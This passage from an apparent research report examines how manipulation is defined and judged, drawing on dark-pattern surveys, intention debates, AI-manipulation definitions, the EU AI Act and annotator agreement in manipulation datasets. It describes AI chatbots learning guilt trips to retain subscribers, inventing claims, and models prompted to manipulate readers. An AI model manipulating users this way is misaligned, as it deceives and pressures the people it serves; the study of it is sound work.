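The most useful experiment on this question varied the harm and the method separately. In *Defining the Boundaries of Marketing Influence*, Leszczyńska studied which online marketing practices the public finds unacceptable, because she argues that consumer law should take account of public norms. In June 2023 she used the survey platform Prolific to recruit a sample of Americans that roughly matched the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity, though people over 65 were underrepresented. The analysis included 1,190 people.

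Everyone read about a dating app with a free seven-day trial, for which users had to give an email address and credit card details. When the trial ended, the app offered another month in one of four ways:

- a neutral notification with a button to extend and a button to cancel;
- the same notification with the extend button in green and the cancel button in grey;
- the neutral notification, sent again every day until the user agreed;
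- an automatic extension that users could cancel only by emailing customer service. Designers call this a *roach motel*, because it is easy to get into and hard to get out of.

Leszczyńska crossed these with three consequences. The extra month was free, was free but meant the app would now share users' data, including their interests and sexual orientation, with third parties, or cost $9.99. This made twelve versions, and 91 to 107 people read each one.

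Participants first rated how much the app threatened users' freedom of choice. Six days later they read the same version again and rated how morally acceptable it was. Leszczyńska separated the two sets of questions so that thinking about freedom would not influence the moral judgments. The table compares the two consequences with the free month, and the three practices with the neutral notification.

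| | Threat to freedom (7-point scale) | Moral acceptability (6-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data | +0.43 | −0.70 |
| Charging $9.99 | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Green and grey buttons | +0.26 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Daily notifications | +0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Roach motel | +0.64 | −0.63 |

Of the moral ratings, 76.9% were on the "acceptable" side. People objected to two things, sharing data and making it hard to leave (a "roach motel"). They objected to the roach motel even when the extra month was free and the app shared no data. Leszczyńska advises caution about this comparison, which she had not planned in advance, but it suggests that people can condemn a method that does no further harm.

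Data sharing did not significantly widen the gap in acceptability between the three practices and the neutral notification. It lowered acceptability by 0.89 points even with the neutral notification, which hardly involved a method to object to. So people seem to have objected to the data sharing and the roach motel separately, and added the two objections together. An assessor who does this will give a harmful message a worse moral rating without thinking that the harm made the method worse.

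The ratings of freedom are a little less clear. Sharing data raised the perceived threat to freedom by only 0.21 points with the neutral notification, which could be chance, but by about half a point with each of the three practices. We would expect this if people took the harm as a sign that the practice was there to trap users. But the gap between the neutral notification and the practices could also be chance. Leszczyńska had planned for 1,704 participants, and with about a hundred people per version, the experiment would probably have missed a modest interaction.

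The threat score averaged people's ratings of four statements. One was "The app tries to manipulate the users", and the others were that the app threatened users' freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them and tried to pressure them. Leszczyńska doesn't report the statements separately, so no result here is about the word "manipulate" alone. But people answered all four very consistently, so the ratings of manipulation probably followed much the same pattern as the average. If they did, the roach motel with a free month is evidence that manipulation doesn't require harm, since its threat score was also higher than the neutral notification's.

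Money probably had no effect because the "monetary harm" was so mild. In the neutral version, the app tells users the price and lets them say no, which is just an offer to sell something. Leszczyńska suggests that people may also blame users who fall for tactics that cost them money, or overestimate how easily users can resist. A hidden charge, or a fee that the user couldn't afford, would have better tested whether financial harm matters.

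About 30% of participants dropped out between the two stages, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Participants judged the app without experiencing its tactics. Leszczyńska lists this as a limitation, but for a panel it is an advantage, because panel members are in the same position.

Johnson, Barlow and Ghuman (2020), in *Depends on the Consequences*, report that consequences matter a great deal, but their study is much weaker. They asked 50 people how morally wrong it would be to run marketing campaigns that varied in how many people they persuaded and in whether the results were good, neutral or bad for the consumer. According to the abstract, people judged more persuasive campaigns more harshly only when the results were bad.

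This might be true, but the paper gives little reason to be confident. It reports a p-value of 1.8, but a p-value is a probability and can't exceed 1. One passage says that disapproval grew as the consequences went from negative to positive, which contradicts the abstract. And participants rated wrongness, not manipulation. Johnson and colleagues infer from these ratings that people suspected manipulation when a persuasive campaign harmed consumers, but someone can think it very wrong to sell cigarettes even with an honest advert.

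The planned follow-up was more promising. It replaced the advert with a mind-altering "marketing ray gun" that makes people want the product, which clearly bypasses reason. If readers still minded the ray gun less when it sold healthy snacks, that would show that good consequences soften moral judgments even when the method clearly bypasses reason. Asking them whether the snack buyers had been manipulated would show whether consequences also affect how they use the word "manipulated".

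### The same method for a goal people dislike

There is better evidence that an assessor's opinion of the goal can bias their judgement. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) described five kinds of nudge to 462 American adults and illustrated each with a politically liberal or conservative goal. One nudge, for example, was telling people how others behave so that more of them use a government programme. Some participants read that it was used to get poor people to take up food assistance, and others that it was used to get rich people to claim tax breaks.

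The researchers told participants to put the example aside and judge the method in general. Participants rated how far they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. Liberals judged the same method more favourably after a liberal example, and conservatives after a conservative one. The choice of example shifted the combined score by 0.62 standard deviations among people who called themselves very liberal, and by 0.26 in the other direction among those who called themselves very conservative.

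The study described the method in the same words each time, so the goal could hardly have been evidence about the method. The goal wasn't a plausible criterion either, since the question was about using the method for any goal. When the researchers left out the examples, liberals and conservatives no longer differed. Bias is therefore the best explanation, and telling participants to ignore the example was not enough to remove it.

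Policy experience didn't remove this pattern either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found it among 107 senior state and local officials who judged automatic enrolment, which signs people up for something unless they opt out. It also appeared among 48 city mayors, although the result fell just short of significance in so small a sample. These officials were not experts on manipulation, so these results don't show how a philosopher would have answered. The study also combined "manipulative" with the five other ratings, and disliking a goal isn't the same as thinking it harms the person nudged. But the mechanism could easily affect a panel. An assessor who thinks companion apps are bad for lonely people may find Martin's message more manipulative than the same words from a charity asking him to renew a donation.

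### Whether experts would follow a neutral definition

Research on happiness gives some reason to doubt that a neutral definition protects an expert assessor from this. Psychologists who study happiness generally define it as frequent good feelings, few bad ones and satisfaction with life, so a contented murderer counts as happy.

In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether researchers judge cases that way. They recruited 324 non-researchers, 140 researchers in other areas and 129 experts on happiness. Participants read about someone who felt good, rarely felt bad and was highly satisfied with life. The person lived either a morally good life, for example by caring for sick children, or a morally bad one, for example by killing them. Phillips and colleagues kept only the answers of participants who confirmed that the person felt all three ways.

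Participants rated their agreement that a person was happy on a seven-point scale, averaging 6.34 for morally good people and 5.44 for morally bad ones. The gap was almost as large (6.48 against 5.63) when the same participants read both versions and could see that only the morality differed. Expertise made no detectable difference, so researchers who define happiness without mentioning morality were apparently as reluctant as anyone else to call a bad person happy. Even so, most people rated the bad person above the midpoint of the scale.

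Phillips and colleagues then compared three explanations that match the three roles of harm. Morality might be part of the ordinary concept of happiness, it might lead people to infer that the bad person felt worse, or it might bias them. If people were unwilling to grant a good thing to a bad person, the effect should shrink when they think less of happiness, but it didn't shrink among participants who had watched a lecture on the drawbacks of happiness. Participants also rated a violent white supremacist as happier (5.74) than a shallow liar (5.23), though such a bias should lead them to rate the worst people as least happy.

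The results also count against the explanation that participants inferred different feelings in the two people. Participants who rated whether the person "feels good" gave good and bad people almost the same score (6.60 and 6.57), but the gap returned when others rated whether the person "is happy". Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness. Participants' own explanations fit this conclusion less well. Only about 22% said that morality bore directly on happiness, while about 48% said that the two people felt different, although the stories described their feelings identically. These follow-up experiments also used members of the public, so they don't show why the experts answered as they did.

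The experts may not have been inconsistent, because nobody asked them to apply the psychological definition. They read that someone "is happy" and may have taken the word in its ordinary sense. Experts on manipulation could do the same if a panel's form asks only "Was this message manipulative?" An expert whose published definition of manipulation is neutral might still read "manipulative" as an accusation and hesitate to apply it to a message that did some good.

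The comparison has limits, because none of these studies tested experts on manipulation, and "happy" is a compliment while "manipulative" is a criticism. In a simple direct test, experts would rate how manipulative two messages are. In both, a copywriter sends Martin an open guilt trip that she has chosen only because guilt works. One message gets him to renew the app, and the other gets him to book an overdue cancer screening. Some experts would read only the plain question before rating the messages, and others would also read a reminder to apply their own definition.

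Some experts could defend rating the two messages differently. On Noggle's account, it matters whether the copywriter thinks the guilt is appropriate, and she might believe that Martin owes it to his family to get screened but owes a chatbot nothing. Klenk could not defend the difference, because his criterion is whether she cared about revealing reasons to Martin, and she didn't in either version.

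## Whether manipulation requires an intention

A copywriter can have intentions, but suppose that software wrote Martin's message. The company had set the software the goal of keeping subscribers. It tried thousands of replies on customers who mentioned cancelling, and appeals to guilt brought in the most renewals. Nobody at the company chose to use guilt or knew that the software was using it.

If only someone with intentions can manipulate, Ruth and Omar can look for intentions in the software, look for them at the company, or conclude that nobody manipulated Martin. Jongepier and Klenk explain that if technology can't have intentions, it can make a human manipulator more effective but can't itself manipulate. Since no person in this case chose to use guilt, Martin would not have been manipulated, even though he would have read the same words if someone had chosen it.

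The chatbot's statement in the transcript, "I'm trying to make you feel guilty", is weak evidence of an intention, although the same words from a person would be a confession. The software may have produced the sentence because characters in novels talk like that, or because the sentence itself led people to buy subscriptions.

### Manipulating someone by accident

Jongepier and Klenk quote an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron in which someone apologizes for manipulating you and adds, "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". Baron suggests that this sounds strange because it implies that people can manipulate unintentionally. We would accept the same excuse from someone who had stepped on our foot. Jongepier and Klenk add that manipulation seems to call for blame or praise, which people usually reserve for those who can form intentions.

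Another possible explanation for the strangeness is that we may not believe the speaker, since getting people to do what you want usually takes some attention. "I'm sorry, I was guilt-tripping you and didn't notice" sounds fairly natural after a quarrel with a sister. So does a company's apology that its app manipulated customers in a way nobody there had foreseen.

Baron's own requirement is also weaker than the apology suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough to aim at getting the other person to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it, and you needn't be aware of that intention. On this view, people can manipulate without intending to manipulate, but they must still intend to get the other person to do what they want.

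Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant gifts for relatives she feels pay her too little attention. In Manne's telling, the gifts look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. But the encyclopedia points out that young children sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, and it would be odd for a theory to rule that out.

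Joan's case is less useful for thinking about software than it first appears. It is convincing because she plausibly does want her relatives to feel bad, and might admit it to a good therapist. The case is evidence that the intention behind manipulation can be unconscious, but it does not show that something with no wishes at all can manipulate.

### Aiming at a feature and merely having it

A definition of manipulation can require that the influencer aims at some feature, such as causing a false belief, or only that the influence has that feature. Among people, the aim and the feature usually occur together, but with software one often occurs without the other.

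Suppose the chatbot tells Martin that a Portuguese course is coming next month, but it made this up, as language models sometimes do. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt to give Martin a faulty belief, so if nobody attempted that, the message isn't manipulation. If producing a false belief is enough, the message is manipulation, but so is the mistake of an honest shop assistant who misremembers a delivery date. Requiring the influence to be hidden raises the same problem. An influence may be invisible to Martin because someone concealed it, or because nobody, including the developers, understands why it works.

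*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by Klenk, takes a middle course by asking whether an influence is *non-accidental* rather than whether it is intentional. YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching because it is optimised to maximise engagement, so its influence is non-accidental even if the system has no intentions. By this test, the shop assistant's slip is an accident, but the chatbot's falsehoods are non-accidental if it invents courses more often because customers who hear about them renew.

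Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, which also doesn't require an intention to manipulate. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one they used had not revealed reasons to the other person. A persuader would have, unlike a manipulator. Klenk suggests that researchers could study such questions with causal models. A single transcript can't show whether a software system would have switched methods, but researchers could also test this by giving the system simulated customers who respond to guilt but not to arguments and seeing whether it drops the arguments.

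Software may care about nothing. If carelessness is just the absence of care, then everything such a system does to persuade people is manipulative, even a sound argument about the price of Portuguese lessons, and the word no longer distinguishes its good messages from its bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to narrow the idea. A technology might count as manipulative only to the extent that the way it operates doesn't embody a concern for how it influences people. A company could build in some concern by penalising appeals to guilt during training. Alternatively, the carelessness could be the designer's, for not doing enough to keep the system from using manipulative methods. The second version lets a panel hold somebody responsible, but the panel would need to know what the company had tested.

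Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also considers the question from Martin's side. Manipulating is an action, while being manipulated is something that happens to a person, so the two may need separate definitions. Klenk imagines that Iago is a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with how Othello came to believe that his wife was unfaithful is still wrong, so Othello was manipulated whether or not a cyborg can intend anything. The same could be true of Martin.

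The cyborg is a good reason to keep the two questions separate. Klenk's answer to the second is harder to use, because he holds that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Ruth and Omar would have to decide whether the guilt trip wronged Martin, which is close to what they already disagreed about. Klenk also expects any real case of manipulated behaviour, even one that results from flirting, to involve some injustice, however minor, so it is hard to find a counterexample.

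### How a manipulator's intentions affect blame

Psychologists have tested whether a manipulator's intentions change how people judge the person being manipulated. Their experiments measure judgments of blame, responsibility, free will and causation, but not whether people use the word "manipulation", so they are only indirect evidence about the folk concept.

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, had 78 Americans read about factory workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version the government had caused the shortage to make the workers attack, while in the other it had destroyed the food stores by mistake. Nothing suggested that the workers knew about the government's plans. Readers rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed and that the government should be blamed. A second study, with 334 people, kept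 the government's plot in both versions and varied whether the workers raided the village the government intended or a different one.

| | Blame for workers | Blame for government |
|---|---|---|
| Government caused the shortage on purpose | 4.35 | 6.27 |
| Government caused it by mistake | 5.32 | 5.05 |
| Workers raided the intended village | 3.89 | 6.05 |
| Workers raided a different village | 4.27 | 6.01 |

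Readers blamed the workers about a point less when the government had planned the attack, though nothing had changed from the workers' point of view. The second study found a smaller difference in the same direction. It is the more careful comparison because the government did the same things for the same reasons in both versions. Readers blamed the government almost equally in those two versions, so they were probably not just dividing a fixed amount of blame between the government and the workers. In a third study, Phillips and Shaw traced the effect to readers' sense that the government was controlling the workers.

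*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments on which part of manipulation reduces responsibility. In the first, 480 participants each read one version of one of six stories. In one story, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately kills a man by knocking a table into him, as the tourist had planned. In a matching version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman attacks the same man because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

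People held the manipulated killers less responsible. But the tourist differs from the pigeon in many ways, so the later experiments tested separately whether it matters that the influencer is a person, acts deliberately, foresees what the other man will do, intends him to do it, intends the death, and bypasses his thinking to bring it about. In the last experiment the manipulator always intended the action and the death, and either changed the other man's surroundings or bypassed his mental states. Several of these features affected how responsible people judged the killer to be, including intentional influence of any kind, but Murray and Lombrozo conclude that bypassing reduced responsibility most.

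If Ruth learns that a manager planned the guilt trip, she may therefore hold Martin less responsible for renewing, although he read the same message. That doesn't settle whether she would also be more likely to say that he was manipulated. A reader might think that hunger partly excuses the workers in the accidental version and still deny that anyone manipulated them. Researchers could test this by also asking readers of the food-shortage story, "Did the government manipulate the workers?" If many said yes even in the accidental version, the folk concept would not require a plan.

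### Whether people say that machines lie

There is more direct evidence about a related word, "lie". In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 333 people in the United States who read about Ken, a London hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. When a guest asks for the manager, Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. In some versions she is in her office, and in others she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, which makes his statement accidentally true.

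When the statement was false, 92% of people said the human Ken had lied, and 92% said the same of the robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, but when the statement was accidentally true, they attributed that intention to the human more often than to the robot. The robot received about as much blame as the human.

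Under 20% of participants thought Ken had *actually* deceived the guest when his statement happened to be true, yet most still said he had lied. So "lied" seems to depend mainly on what Ken was trying to do, while "deceived" also depends on whether he succeeded. Nobody has shown which of the two words "manipulated" resembles when people apply it to a machine, which is one reason not to treat findings about lying as findings about manipulation.

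Kneer's story also told readers what Ken "thinks" and "knows", and that the robot could make its own decisions. Someone assessing a chatbot transcript would have to infer such things. Kneer cites earlier research in which most people chose not to put an AI system's "knowledge" in scare quotes when they could, which suggests that they meant the word literally. But he also cites research in which people were unwilling to attribute minds to robots explicitly. An assessor might therefore call a chatbot manipulative but, if asked next whether it intended anything, say no.

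When people say "the robot deceived her", they may mean that the people who built it deceived her. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people read about a robot that lied, one that concealed an ability or internal state, or one that appeared to have an ability or state it lacked. They rated the concealment as the most deceptive and approved of it least. The researchers also asked whether other agents were involved in the deception, and a panel's form could usefully include the same question.

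The closest recent evidence on chatbots comes from De Freitas and colleagues' ratings of farewell messages. Readers rated the needy pleas as more manipulative without any proof that somebody had intended the effect. They may have assumed intent, since it is well known that companies want to keep their customers. A better test would show all readers the same guilt-inducing message, but tell some that a manager wrote it and others that the software arrived at it by trial and error.

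### Incentives and planning

AI researchers have looked for measurable substitutes for intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can diagram the paths from the system's actions to its reward. If one of the paths runs through a change in the user, the system has an incentive to change the user. In the case of Martin's app, the path would run from the message to his guilt, then to the renewal, and then to the reward.

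A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, because it may never discover that making people feel guilty serves its objective. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as a separate dimension. A system has *intent* in their sense if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about minds and doesn't excuse the designers. Their co-author Henry Ashton gives one version with four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it.

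Some of these conditions are hard to check without access to the system's internal representations, but adaptation is easier to observe. If guilt stops working on Martin and the app tries flattery, then a discount, and keeps using whatever works, its behavior looks more like planning than habit.

The table applies these definitions to four ways the same guilt trip could have reached Martin. Some of the resulting verdicts are debatable.

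| Origin of the message | Did a person intend it? | Did training reward influencing users? | Did the system plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer wrote it as a fixed reply | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| The software learned that guilt brings renewals | No | Yes | Probably |
| A language model copied the style of novels | No | No | No |
| The software, trained for renewals, tried it once at random | No | Yes | No |

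The random message is a problem for any definition that uses incentives and leaves out intent. The software had an incentive to induce guilt, but it did not send the message for that reason and might never send another. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts such behaviour as manipulation is too lax, even if the behaviour is also covert and harmful.

The imitated message raises the opposite problem. Training a model to predict text rewards it for reproducing the guilt trips in novels, but readers' feelings don't affect its score, so Martin gets a guilt trip from a model that has no incentive to influence him. Carroll and colleagues accept that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. They still consider them important because they expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and designers can change those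 incentives.

Other technical definitions treat intention differently. Carroll and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues' definition for language agents avoids intent and instead requires that the human's response benefit the system. Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, do require intention, defining manipulation as deliberately using a victim as an instrument while making sure to conceal it. Martin's message would not count as manipulation under that definition, even if a manager had dictated every word, because it concealed nothing. A technical definition is therefore not necessarily neutral, and an expert assessor from computer science could side with either Ruth or Omar.

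### The EU's "objective, or the effect"

Lawmakers also have to decide whether manipulation requires an intention. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

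Because the Act includes the words "or the effect", a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm either. But "purposefully" seems to require a purpose behind the technique, even where there was none behind its results. If that has to be a human purpose, this part of the ban might not cover software that learns to use guilt trips by trial and error.

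Before the EU AI Act was final, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that purposeful techniques be identified by incentives, intent and covertness. They understood intent as planning, much as Carroll and colleagues do. Software that had learned to use guilt could then meet the requirement of purpose even if nobody at the company chose it, but a system that was only incidentally manipulative would not.

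*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers two other options. A system's intention could come from its designer's, or foreseeable harm could take the place of intention, as it does in negligence law. The paper acknowledges that the first option becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer. Foreseeability handles that case better, since a company that rewards software for getting renewals can reasonably expect it to find some unpleasant ways to do so. The paper's own example is a platform that keeps people scrolling when they want to stop. Each time, they may only miss a chore such as laundry, but the lost time can add up to years.

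Martin's message would probably be lawful under Article 5 on any of these readings, because an unwanted subscription is hardly significant harm and nobody knows whether he would have renewed anyway. Ruth could accept that and still call the message manipulative. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", so a panel advising a regulator would have to use its own concept of manipulation for that part of the test.

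## How the choice of assessors changes verdicts on AI persuasion

A company or regulator will usually want to know how often a chatbot manipulates people and whether a rival's chatbot does so more, not just whether one message manipulated Martin. To measure this, it has a panel judge many transcripts and counts the verdicts. Disagreements like Ruth and Omar's over one guilt trip can then determine which chatbot looks more manipulative.

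### Two systems, two panels

In an invented example, a regulator collects 100 transcripts from each of two AI systems. System X's transcripts include 10 with lies, 20 with open guilt trips and 5 with true but misleadingly selected facts. System Y's include 10 with lies, 5 with open guilt trips and 20 with misleadingly selected facts. No transcript contains more than one of these tactics, and nobody would object to the rest.

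One panel consists of people like Ruth, who count lies and guilt trips as manipulation but regard choosing which true facts to mention as ordinary salesmanship. The other consists of people like Omar, who think manipulation has to be hidden, so they count lies and the selective use of true facts.

| Who decides | Manipulative transcripts, system X | Manipulative transcripts, system Y |
|---|---|---|
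| Panel that counts lies and guilt trips | 30 | 15 |
| Panel that counts lies and selected facts | 15 | 30 |
| Either panel's verdict is enough | 35 | 35 |
| Both panels must agree | 10 | 10 |

Ruth's panel finds X twice as manipulative as Y, and Omar's panel finds the reverse, though nobody misread a transcript. The regulator gets a tie however it combines the panels' verdicts. The tie doesn't show that X mostly pressures people, while Y mostly misleads them.

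Putting both kinds of people on one panel and taking a majority vote doesn't help much. A panel of three assessors who judge like Ruth and two who judge like Omar would find 30 and 15. Replacing one of the three with someone who judges like Omar would reverse those findings to 15 and 30.

A stricter panel counts fewer transcripts as manipulative, but it usually ranks the systems in the same order unless one system's guilt trips are much milder than the other's. Suppose the panel's members share Ruth's concept but count only the worse half of the lies and guilt trips. They find 15 manipulative transcripts from X and seven or eight from Y, so X still looks twice as bad.

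This example uses numbers that make the two panels disagree about which system is worse. If X used more of every tactic than Y, both panels would rank X as worse. The choice of assessors matters most when two systems manipulate people in different ways.

### Who has done the judging

Students have done much of the judging for published datasets. *MentalManip*, *SELF-PERCEPT* and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) all recruited them. For *CLAIM* (2025), the four researchers labelled courtroom dialogues themselves, drawing partly on inferences from language models.

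Those four projects concern people talking to people, while three others assessed text written by AI systems. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained 14 people with university degrees to score conversations. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) hired people through Prolific. Akbulut and colleagues relied mainly on an AI judge, which they checked against human labels.

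| Project | Material | Who judged | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | 4,000 film dialogues | 17 trained students, three per dialogue | Language that influences someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | 220 dialogues from the reality show Survivor | Five trained students | 11 techniques |
| Gao and colleagues | 5,000 dialogues from web videos | 12 students who had passed a test, three per dialogue | The same definition as *MentalManip* |
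| *CLAIM* | 1,063 courtroom dialogues | The four researchers | 11 techniques |
| Yue and colleagues | 1,680 AI conversations | 14 trained graduates, two per conversation, and an AI judge | Covert influence, divided into 15 strategies |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | AI answers to 130 questions | Prolific workers, three per question | Bias and dishonesty, with 13 types as examples |
| Akbulut and colleagues | AI replies about public policy | An AI judge | Eight cues |

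Most of these assessors fall between lay and expert. The students learned the definition from tutorials and written instructions, but this brief training didn't make them experts in the philosophy of manipulation or the science of persuasion. The Prolific workers come closest to lay assessors, although they also read short descriptions of 13 types of manipulation before they started.

The lists differ enough to produce all three results from the invented example. Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues include appeals to guilt and false promises but not misleading selection, so a judge using them would find system X worse. Eshuijs and colleagues' list includes emotional manipulation, several kinds of falsehood, cherry-picked evidence and "strategic omission", so it would probably produce a tie at 35. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective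 hidden from them. If X openly states the aim of its guilt trips, as Martin's app did, they fall outside that definition and Y looks worse.

Akbulut and colleagues told every model in their experiments to argue for one side, so they could hardly have counted a one-sided choice of facts as manipulation. A judge who did might have flagged nearly every conversation.

*MentalManip*'s definition has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it covers almost any sales pitch, including the copywriter's sound argument about the price of Portuguese lessons, because that argument influences Martin's perception for her company's benefit. The students evidently didn't read it so literally, since about a third of their votes were "not manipulative". They must have relied partly on the techniques they had been taught and partly on their own sense of the word.

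Researchers also shape the results by deciding what the assessors read. Manipulation is rare in ordinary dialogue, so the *MentalManip* team first used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to search film scripts for it. The team checked 1,378 flagged dialogues and accepted only 464. It then trained a classifier on those decisions and used it to find most of the dialogues that went to the students. The researchers' concept of manipulation therefore influenced the dataset before any student voted. The check also shows how much the choice of assessor can matter, since the researchers rejected about two-thirds of the dialogues that the model had judged manipulative.

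### What kappa measures

Two assessors who vote at random will still agree some of the time. *Kappa* is a measure of how much better than that they do:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the assessors would agree if each kept the same share of "manipulative" votes but assigned them at random. Suppose two people each call 50 of 100 transcripts manipulative, and they agree on 80. If they voted at random, they would agree on 50 on average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

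Now suppose each calls only 10 transcripts manipulative and they agree on 90. Random votes at that rate would agree on 82, because two people who rarely flag anything will usually both say no. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. These two agree more often than the first pair but have a lower kappa, since most of their agreement is on transcripts neither called manipulative.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two assessors. *MentalManip* reports a kappa of 0.596. Together with the published totals, this implies that two students who read the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time, compared with about 55% expected by chance. *SELF-PERCEPT*'s five students reached a lower kappa, 0.429, but they read different dialogues with a different mixture of tactics, so the gap doesn't show that they were worse assessors.

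Even with the same students, dialogues and definition, the share of dialogues counted as manipulative also depends on the voting rule. *MentalManip* offers one version of its labels based on majority votes and another restricted to the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students agreed. The proportions in each version imply that about 2,015 dialogues received three votes for "manipulative", 800 received two, 285 received one and 900 received none. The share is therefore 50% if all three students must vote "manipulative", 70% if a majority must, and 78% if one vote is enough.

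Some projects instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in a similar way but can also give partial credit for near misses, so the two measures are hard to compare. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden aims, two trained annotators rated 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. They gave the same score only 35% of the time, but alpha was 0.61 because a 4 and a 5 count as a small disagreement. *MentalManip* reported almost the same coefficient, although its pairs of students matched 82% of the time on a simpler yes-or-no question.

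### Choosing assessors who already agree

Researchers can increase agreement among assessors by selecting people who agree. Gao and colleagues trained their applicants, then tested them on 100 dialogues that *MentalManip*'s annotators had labelled unanimously. They kept only the 12 applicants who matched at least 85% of the existing labels.

Suppose Ruth and Omar both apply, and 20 of the 100 dialogues count as manipulative only because of open pressure. Omar reads every dialogue carefully but marks those 20 as not manipulative, because nothing in them was hidden. He scores 80% and fails. Ruth shares the original students' concept, makes ten careless mistakes and passes with 90%. A low score can reflect either a different concept of manipulation or a lack of attention, and in this case the test selects the less careful reader.

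The annotators who remain will probably agree with one another more than the applicants did, partly because people who would have disagreed have left. The higher agreement is therefore poor evidence that most people share this concept of manipulation.

Screening is still reasonable if the aim is to apply one definition consistently. Gao and colleagues wanted to train software to detect manipulation under a stated definition, so they needed annotators who would follow it. The test used dialogues that had already received unanimous votes, so most were presumably clear cases, and annotators could make up to 15 mistakes, which left some room for disagreement over the rest.

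The students who labelled *MentalManip* set the standard for the students who labelled the newer dataset, so the two datasets are not independent, and software that does well on both may have matched the same concept twice. A regulator who used a test like this to recruit a panel would also be choosing a concept of manipulation when writing the answer key, perhaps without noticing.

### A clear majority, but not about the same cases

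When Eshuijs and colleagues checked their data with human readers, they found that assessors can also agree about a set of messages as a whole while disagreeing about the individual messages in it.

Researchers had a small language model answer each of 130 questions normally, and then again with instructions to manipulate the reader subtly. They called the second answer "provoked". For a third answer, they kept the same instructions but added a *steering vector*, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards some kind of behaviour, in this case honesty. For each question, three Prolific workers chose the most and least manipulative of the three answers.

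In 72% of ratings, workers ranked the provoked answer as more manipulative than the normal one. But two workers judging the same question agreed on this comparison only 59% of the time, when chance would have produced 60%.

The chance figure assumes that each worker has a 72% chance of picking the provoked answer, whatever it says. Two workers would then both pick it 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72) and both pick the normal answer 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28), so they would agree on 60% of questions by chance.

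Taking a majority vote makes the result look stronger. Across nine types of manipulation, 77% of individual ratings went against the provoked answer, but the majority went against it on 92% of questions. Eshuijs and colleagues roughly reproduced the majority result by simulating three workers who shared only an overall leaning and had no insight into particular questions. The study started with 13 types but dropped four, including false dichotomies, because the normal answers sometimes contained them too or the provoked ones were too subtle.

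Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the ambiguity of subtle manipulation and to lopsided votes, which make chance agreement high. Lopsided votes explain why a decent rate of agreement can produce a low coefficient, but not why agreement was no better than chance. If all three workers had chosen the provoked answer on the same 72% of questions, they would have agreed every time despite the lopsided votes.

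The workers recognised some of the same manipulation, but not much of it. For the full ranking of all three answers, alpha was 0.23 across the nine types the researchers kept. The workers' majority votes also matched an AI judge's on 84% of the questions without ties, compared with 77% expected by chance.

The panel's votes may be enough to show that a model instructed to manipulate people writes more manipulative answers than one without that instruction, but not to tell Martin that his particular message was manipulative, since three other readers might well have voted the other way.

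### When an AI system is the judge

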